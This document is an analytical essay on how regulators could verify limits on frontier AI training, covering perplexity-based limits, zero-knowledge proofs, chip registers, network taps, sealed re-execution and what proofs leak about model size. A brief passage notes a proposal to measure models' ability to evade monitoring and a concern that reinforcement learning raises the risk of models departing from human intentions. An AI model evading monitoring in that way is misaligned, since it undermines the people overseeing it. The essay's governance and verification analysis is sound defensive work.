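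Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. In bits, the errors are 1, 2, 1 and 3, so the average error, or loss, is 1.75. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens. Since some models use longer tokens than others, a fair comparison would measure the error per character.

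A proof of compliance with such a limit would establish a fixed statement about a forward pass, of the kind that zkLLMPoT already proves. It wouldn't need a training record, because the test measures the model's ability regardless of whether that ability came from declared steps, inherited weights or synthetic text.

Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commenter was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a limit on ability, a fixed compute limit becomes weaker as methods improve.

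A good test result is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a poor one. If a model predicts a long, unseen text well, its weights must contain the ability to do so, because luck would not produce that result. A poor result may have causes other than a lack of ability. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 90 per cent, and another always gives it 60 per cent. Their losses are 0.15 and 0.74 bits per token. Yet both rank the correct token first every time, so a program that always takes the most likely token would get identical text from them.

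A range proof can show that a model's loss is at least 0.7 as easily as it can show that the loss is at most 0.7. A loss of at most 0.7 supports the conclusion that the model is at least as able as that score indicates. But a limit requires evidence that the model is at most that able, and a proof that the loss is at least 0.7 does not provide it.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot show that a model lacks a capability, for a reason similar to why it cannot rule out undeclared runs. A developer can prove that a model can do something with one successful example, which serves as the witness (the secret values used to construct the proof). Proving that the model cannot do it would require covering every prompt, every additional tool and every kind of further training, and no single witness can do that.

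Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, criticised the proposal partly on these grounds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could change training in ways that worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost to themselves.

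Loss also misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, because it measures only pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models depart from human intentions.

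The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 suggest that a model's score and its usefulness don't always go together, so a developer's need for a good product to sell may not stop it from making its model look worse. The model measured for the limit is also not the one that customers use. A regulator would need a further proof that the released model came from the tested one, and a proof about one model doesn't cover others that the developer may have.

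In addition to loss, Kaplan proposes tracking overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would show more than loss alone, but a low score on any of them has the same weakness as a high loss.

Proofs would better fit another part of Pachocki's proposal, under which developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Reaching a milestone is an "at least" claim. For example, a developer could commit to a monitoring program and then prove that it detected at least 95 of 100 problems chosen by an auditor. The proof would show that the developer had met the condition for crossing the limit, but not that it had stayed below the limit until then.

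### Evidence from outside the proof

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because correct accounts of declared uranium don't show that a country has no other uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they combine material accounts with inspections. Since the Additional Protocol of 1997, they have also used environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the environment, so most proposals start with the chips.

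Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, while many small data centres can work together on one training run. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start immediately if governments granted access. Chips could also prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world within a certain time, but the secret key in each chip would need better protection.

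A developer can use a register of its chips to account for the chips' time. For example, 20,000 registered chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second in practice provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million of them. If the developer can show that the chips spent 95 per cent of their time on permitted work, the unexplained 2.2 million chip-hours are enough for only 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

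The same 5 per cent would add up to 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months, so the accounts have to carry over from one period to the next. They also have to use a realistic maximum speed for the chips. If they do both, the register supports the exclusivity claim in a way that a training record cannot. For Scher and Thiergart, the final argument is that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A zero-knowledge proof could show the total hours while hiding how the developer used them.

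An auditor can check the declared record with network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, to see whether the declared work matches what the machines exchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two versions, one in which the auditor owns a separate device on the cable and one in which the developer's network cards sign their own readings. The cards would be quicker to introduce but offer weaker protection against tampering with their software or supply chain. Neither version captures traffic between chips inside the same machine.

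MIRI would let the tap send out only hashes, which the developer would recompute to check that the tap reveals nothing else. Ideally, an auditor could account for all traffic leaving a group of machines by rerunning the declared work. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use commercial taps. Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to record traffic in Frankfurt. For chips used to answer users' questions, the monitored group could contain a few hundred chips. For training, it might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster connections. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that can handle the 400 gigabits per second or more that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require.

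Taps would not detect work that stays inside a machine. MIRI suggests filling all free memory with random data, then requiring the machine to return randomly chosen parts of it within a short time. A machine that passes has little memory left for undeclared work. Filling the fast memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

An auditor can check a sample of the recorded work by running it again. In MIRI's design, this happens in a sealed facility, perhaps no larger than three server racks, inside the developer's data centre. The developer, the auditor and a third party each repeat the calculation on computers they supply, and the facility releases a short verdict only if the results match. The auditor can use fast chips that it doesn't trust, as long as it keeps the developer's claimed result off them, because a chip without that result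 can match it only by doing the calculation.

Re-execution supports the validity claim, and together with taps it supports the origin claim. The parts exist, but the complete system is still a draft. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three safeguards, at least one of which would be needed to be confident that checks on chips used for answering questions would substantially slow secret training on them. The safeguards are a proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computing, memory wipes every few minutes, or reruns that leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output capacity for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of these thresholds. MIRI estimates that wiping the fast memory alone would take tens of minutes, which is much too slow for a wipe every few minutes.

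Special hardware could replace some of these checks. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that signs a statement about which program it ran. Such chips are on sale, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A more ambitious design puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives counting FLOP across several chips as an example of what such a processor could guarantee.

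Estimates of when this hardware could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years, but they also include manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, which probably explains much of the difference.

Hardware can also make large training runs impractical without recording what a chip does. In principle, engineers could build a model's weights permanently into a chip, so that the chip could run only that model. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as possible but very restrictive, since each chip would need its own manufacturing process and model designs keep changing. Limiting the connections between chips is more flexible. Scher and Thiergart give the example of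 groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside.

Slow connections hinder training far more than answering questions. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes, but the gradients of a model like Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. Sending them once at 10 megabytes per second would take more than 22 hours, while a normal training step takes about six seconds. Developers can reduce this traffic by exchanging updates less often, and Scher and Thiergart consider progress in such methods one of the main difficulties for verification.

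A 2026 paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, bases a verification protocol on a related difference between answering questions and training. An auditor can check each answer separately because it depends only on fixed weights and a fairly short input, whereas a training step depends on all the steps before it. The paper argues that question-answering work naturally divides into separate compartments, that large training runs cannot, and that a data centre could not pass the protocol while training a leading model, even with an algorithm designed to pass it.

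This supports an exclusivity claim for one facility without revealing confidential information. It would complement a proof of training, because the developer would prove the record of the cluster with the declared run and also prove that its other data centres did no large-scale training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies the idea to a design in which groups of chips have restricted traffic and a router distributes work at random. The design aims either to rule out large-scale training or to make a model ten times larger than today's too expensive to train. Both proposals cover only facilities that the developer has declared.

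Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal a training run that no record or register contains, because an employee may know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, and inspectors in other fields already use them. However, the absence of a whistleblower is only weak evidence that no unrecorded run took place.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What a checker has to trust | Maturity |
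|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Validity | The cryptography and the public checking program | Single steps proved, no large run |
| Chip register and time accounts | Exclusivity on registered chips | Inspectors and records of chip sales | Counting could start now, checking the accounts needs research |
| Network taps | Origin, and exclusivity within the monitored cluster | The taps and the people who guard the cables | Commercial devices exist, but not for this purpose at full training speed |
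| Re-execution in a sealed facility | Validity of the sampled work | The checker's own computers and physical security | Draft design with existing parts |
| Attested hardware | Validity and the amount of computing | The chip's maker or an open design | Early versions on sale, stronger ones in development |
| Compartmentalization | No large training run in a declared facility | The facility's boundaries and the analysis of possible algorithms | Published protocols and a company design |

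### Re-execution first or proofs first

MIRI makes re-execution its first plan mainly because it wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months. Reruns work with existing chips and programs. They also let an auditor use complex software, including AI inspectors, to judge what a model was used for. MIRI considers this essential because a FLOP total is little evidence of whether a developer followed rules such as those on dangerous uses.

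Zero-knowledge proofs would have to reproduce the chips' floating-point arithmetic, including the order of additions. MIRI describes this as an open problem. The computing needed for proofs is a smaller obstacle, because an auditor needs only a sample. For a company that has 200,000 chips and answers users' questions with a model of 13 billion weights, MIRI calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. These figures apply to single forward passes, which are much easier to prove than training steps.

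Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put proofs first because special hardware would make rival states depend on a few chip companies and would take years longer than their design. Both are good reasons to avoid custom chips, but they are much weaker objections to MIRI's first plan, which also avoids chips that both sides would have to trust and runs on computers each side chooses for itself.

The better argument for zero-knowledge proofs is confidentiality, because the weights and data never leave the developer's own machines. In a sealed facility, the auditor's computers process them. MIRI thinks shielding could limit hidden signals from a data centre to less than a kilobit per second. At that speed, copying Llama's weights would take about 200 years, but copying a valuable setting such as a learning rate would take a fraction of a second. MIRI therefore wants much stricter protection for the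 sealed facility, where it thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious.

For the next few years, re-execution looks more realistic than proofs because it needs no breakthrough in proving the backward pass. Both designs involve committing to records during the work and checking a random sample afterwards, so a regulator could start with re-execution, then keep the taps and the commitments and replace the sealed facility once proofs are good enough. The chip register would have to come first, since neither method can sample work on chips that nobody has counted.

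## What the proofs reveal about the weights and the data

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness, because everything in the statement is public. A developer could prove "my total is 6 and the limit is 10" or "my hidden total is at most 10". Both proofs are zero-knowledge, but the first reveals the total because the total is part of the statement.

Observers can also combine the statement with other things they know. Under the formal definition, the proof reveals nothing beyond what they could infer from that combination, but they may be able to infer a great deal.

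### What the public record contains

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what their sampling protocol makes public:

- the commitments to the private description, the data, the weights and the intermediate tables
- the length and schedule of the training run
- the tags that network devices compute from the traffic
- the sizes of the proofs
- the steps, layers and positions that the auditor sampled
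- whether the checks passed

They write that an observer could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale from this metadata. The developer publishes six hashes per layer at every step, so 756 hashes mean 126 layers. The developer could hide the number of layers by combining each step's hashes under a single Merkle root, but this would add about ten hashes to the proof for each table the auditor opens. Proof sizes reveal little, because merged proofs are always about 200 kilobytes.

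The sampled positions reveal more than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for. Suppose the auditor draws 4,605 random column numbers from a table with 16,384 columns. On average, the largest number drawn will be only about four below the true width. Since developers like widths that are multiples of 128, an observer can round up to exactly 16,384. The scaling-law paper that gave the rule of thumb for training compute also has one for the number of weights:

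12 × layers × width² = 12 × 126 × 16,384² ≈ 4.06 × 10^11

That is 406 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. To prevent this, the checking program could derive the positions inside the proof from the auditor's seed and the private dimensions. This would add a few hashes per sample.

How much it matters that a proof reveals a model's size depends on the developer. Meta published the size of its model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that companies attest to the compute, amount of data and number of parameters whenever they release a model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators already require developers to disclose the number of layers and the scale. But a public record, unlike a confidential report to a regulator, also informs competitors and rival states.

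### How a running total gives away the size of a model

Any two values of the public running total, together with the number of steps between them, give the compute per step, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens per batch. If the total rises by 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step and an observer knows that a batch has 16 million tokens, the number of parameters is about

(3.9 × 10^19) ÷ (6 × 16 × 10^6) ≈ 4.06 × 10^11,

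or 406 billion again. The final total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP then gives the amount of training data, about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The batch size is part of the private description, but developers tend to choose round numbers. Batches of 8, 16 and 32 million tokens would imply 813, 406 and 203 billion parameters respectively, and the speed and price of the finished model would help an observer narrow down which is right.

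The total is also exact. An observer could list 200 possible numbers of layers, 256 widths, 500 sizes for the intermediate tables and 20 batch sizes, which make 512 million combinations. A computer can calculate the exact compute per step for each combination and compare it with the published 20-digit number, and probably very few would match.

The developer can prevent this by keeping the total in a commitment and giving a ballot-style range proof for the limit. It then has to commit to each step's cost as well and prove that the cost is right. Take the small Pedersen commitments from the example with the meters, where p = 23, g = 2 and h = 8. There, 8 was a commitment to a total of 6 units. If the next step costs 1 unit and the developer picks the random number 2, the commitment to this cost is

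2^1 × 8^2 = 128, or 13 modulo 23.

Multiplying 8 by 13 modulo 23 gives 12, which is a commitment to the new total of 7. An observer sees only 8, 13 and 12. The 13 could just as well be a commitment to a cost of 5 with the random number 8, since 2^5 × 8^8 is also 13 modulo 23.

Hiding the total takes very little computing compared with the rest of the proof. The main drawback is that outsiders can no longer compare the total with other evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use.

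A proof that hides the total compute of a training run still reveals an upper bound on it. If a developer declares 200,000 steps under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the average step used at most 5 × 10^19 FLOP. With batches of 16 million tokens, the model has at most about 520 billion parameters. A lower limit would reveal more, so the developer should prove compliance with the regulator's limit rather than a lower one of its own. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes its own maximum, which would roughly reveal the planned total if it were only slightly above that total.

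### An electorate of one

Election officials publish exact totals, and these rarely reveal how anyone voted. In *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025) found that precinct totals from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, would have revealed at least one choice for only 19 of the county's 2,089,563 voters.

Totals reveal votes with certainty when everyone in a group votes the same way. If a group has N voters and each supports candidate 1 with probability w₁, candidate 2 with probability w₂ and so on, the expected number of revealed votes is

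N × (w₁^N + w₂^N + …).

With two candidates at 70 and 30 per cent, the formula gives less than 0.01 for 22 voters and about 0.28 for ten. For a single voter it gives 1 whatever the probabilities, and a developer that publishes its total is in the same position as that voter.

A regulator could publish only the sum of several developers' figures, but few companies train the largest models. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the sum and learn the other's. Kuriwaki and colleagues describe the same problem in small voting precincts. If 19 of a precinct's 20 voters choose one candidate and the remaining voter chooses the opponent, that voter can tell from the results how all the others voted.

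Some organisations announce only the winner of an election, for example to spare losing candidates embarrassment. Voters then normally have to trust the officials' count. Huber, Küsters and colleagues, in *Kryvos*, describe a voting system that proves the result without publishing the totals. It works as follows:

1. The voter splits each number on her ballot into random shares, one for each official, that add up to the number. She publishes commitments to the shares and a proof that the ballot is valid.
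2. She encrypts the values that open each commitment so that only the right official can read them.
3. Anyone can combine all the voters' commitments into a commitment to the totals.
4. The officials add up their shares and learn the totals. One of them publishes the winner and a Groth16 proof that the committed totals produce this winner.

The officials learn the totals, but the public learns only who won. Huber and colleagues could not simply add a proof of the result to Helios, because the official who made it would have needed the complete decryption key and could then have decrypted individual ballots. With 1,000 choices on the ballot, the proof takes about 100 seconds on one processor core for almost every voting rule they tried.

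A developer's case is simpler because the developer already knows its total and needs no officials to add up shares. It has to prove only whether that total is within the limit, which is a single yes or no.

### Guesses, questions and inspectors' devices

**Guessable data.** If a hash doesn't include a secret random number, anyone who guesses the hashed data can confirm the guess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include no such number in their formulas for the commitments to the description, the data and the starting weights. This becomes a problem if the starting weights come from a public seed, which a strict bound on earlier computing would require. An observer could guess an architecture, generate its starting weights from the seed and compare their Merkle root with the published one. At the paper's figure of about 100 gigabytes per second for one chip, hashing the weights of a Llama-sized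 model would take about eight seconds per guess.

Adding a secret random number to every entry solves this. The developer can derive all these numbers from one key, which takes roughly one more hash per entry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already use a secret key for the traffic tags for the same reason. But a publisher who wants to know whether the data include a certain book can then no longer look for its hash and needs a proof from the developer.

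**Repeated questions.** Answers that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when an auditor combines them. Suppose an auditor can ask whether the share of computer code in the data is below any chosen threshold. The auditor could halve the possible range with each question and find the share to within 0.1 percentage points after ten questions. Liang and colleagues suggest a test for whether a model was trained on a particular text. An auditor with unlimited questions could use it to check every book in a library catalogue.

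The remedy is to agree in advance on which questions the auditor can ask and how many, and to prove only that each answer lies in a permitted range. An auditor who finds something suspicious can't then follow it up without a new agreement.

**Inspectors' devices.** The traffic between machines can include weights and gradients, so a network tap may receive the numbers that the proof hides. At 400 gigabits per second, all of Llama's weights could pass through one cable in about 16 seconds. The key for the traffic tags must also stay secret from the auditor, but in the stronger version of the design the auditor owns the tap. The auditor must therefore trust the device to report the traffic correctly, and the developer must trust it to keep the key and the traffic secret.

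*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides vet the taps extensively and restrict what the taps can do. This takes time, and the devices would have to be built for it. Scher and Thiergart also advise building AI data centres away from other data centres and military sites, so that close inspection exposes fewer unrelated secrets. That is easier for new data centres than for existing ones.

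### Records that outlast the cryptography

Anyone can copy a public record and keep it until someone breaks the cryptography. A powerful quantum computer, for instance, could decrypt ballots encrypted with ElGamal. This would be serious for a voter even decades later, because the ciphertext contains her whole vote.

Pedersen commitments don't have this weakness. The 13 in the example could be a commitment to 1 or to 5, and no amount of computation can reveal which without the random number. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding. Kryvos uses these commitments, but its public ballots also contain the encrypted shares, so breaking that encryption would still reveal the votes. Putting the ciphertexts on a private board would avoid this, but Huber, Küsters and Reisert (2026) point out in *PQKryvos* that officials could then falsely claim that a ballot was malformed, and outsiders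 could not check.

A developer has an advantage here because it doesn't have to send its secrets to anyone, even in encrypted form. It could publish only perfectly hiding commitments and proofs whose secrecy doesn't depend on how much computing power an observer has. But a quantum computer could work out which power of g equals h, and a developer that had one could then open a commitment to any total it liked. Verifiers could no longer trust new proofs, though old secrets would stay hidden.

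PQKryvos makes the opposite trade. Its commitments are designed to withstand quantum computers, but they hide the votes only as long as a certain mathematical problem stays hard. Its proofs are up to a megabyte in size and take up to 30 seconds to check, while Groth16 proofs are smaller than a kilobyte and take less than a second. But PQKryvos proofs are usually faster to make. A voter who ranks 20 candidates in a Condorcet election needs 1.6 seconds to prove her ballot valid, compared with about 30 in the original Kryvos.

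Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim secrecy only against observers with limited computing power, and only for proofs made one after another within a single audit. Their security argument is incomplete in places. However, the small size of the record limits how much could leak. For a run of 100,000 steps, 756 hashes of 32 bytes per step take up 2.4 gigabytes. The 10,610 proofs in their suggested mix of challenges add 2.1 gigabytes if each is 200 kilobytes. Even if all the cryptography failed, 4.5 gigabytes could hold only a small part of Llama's 810 gigabytes of weights, though it could easily hold the architecture, the learning rate and some of the training text.

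### Proofs compared with reruns

Letting an inspector rerun the work in a sealed facility exposes far more at once, because the facility needs all the weights, the running averages, the batch and the code. If the physical security fails once, a thief could take the complete model.

Reruns are safer in other respects, because the parties can limit the facility's output to a verdict and destroy its computers afterwards. If the statement of a proof reveals too much, everyone learns that information immediately and nobody can retract it.

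A developer that mainly fears the theft of its weights therefore has good reason to prefer proofs. The current design does much less to hide the model's size and architecture, because the running total, the sampled positions and the unpadded hashes all help an observer guess them. Cryptographers know how to fix all three, and the fixes would add little computation.
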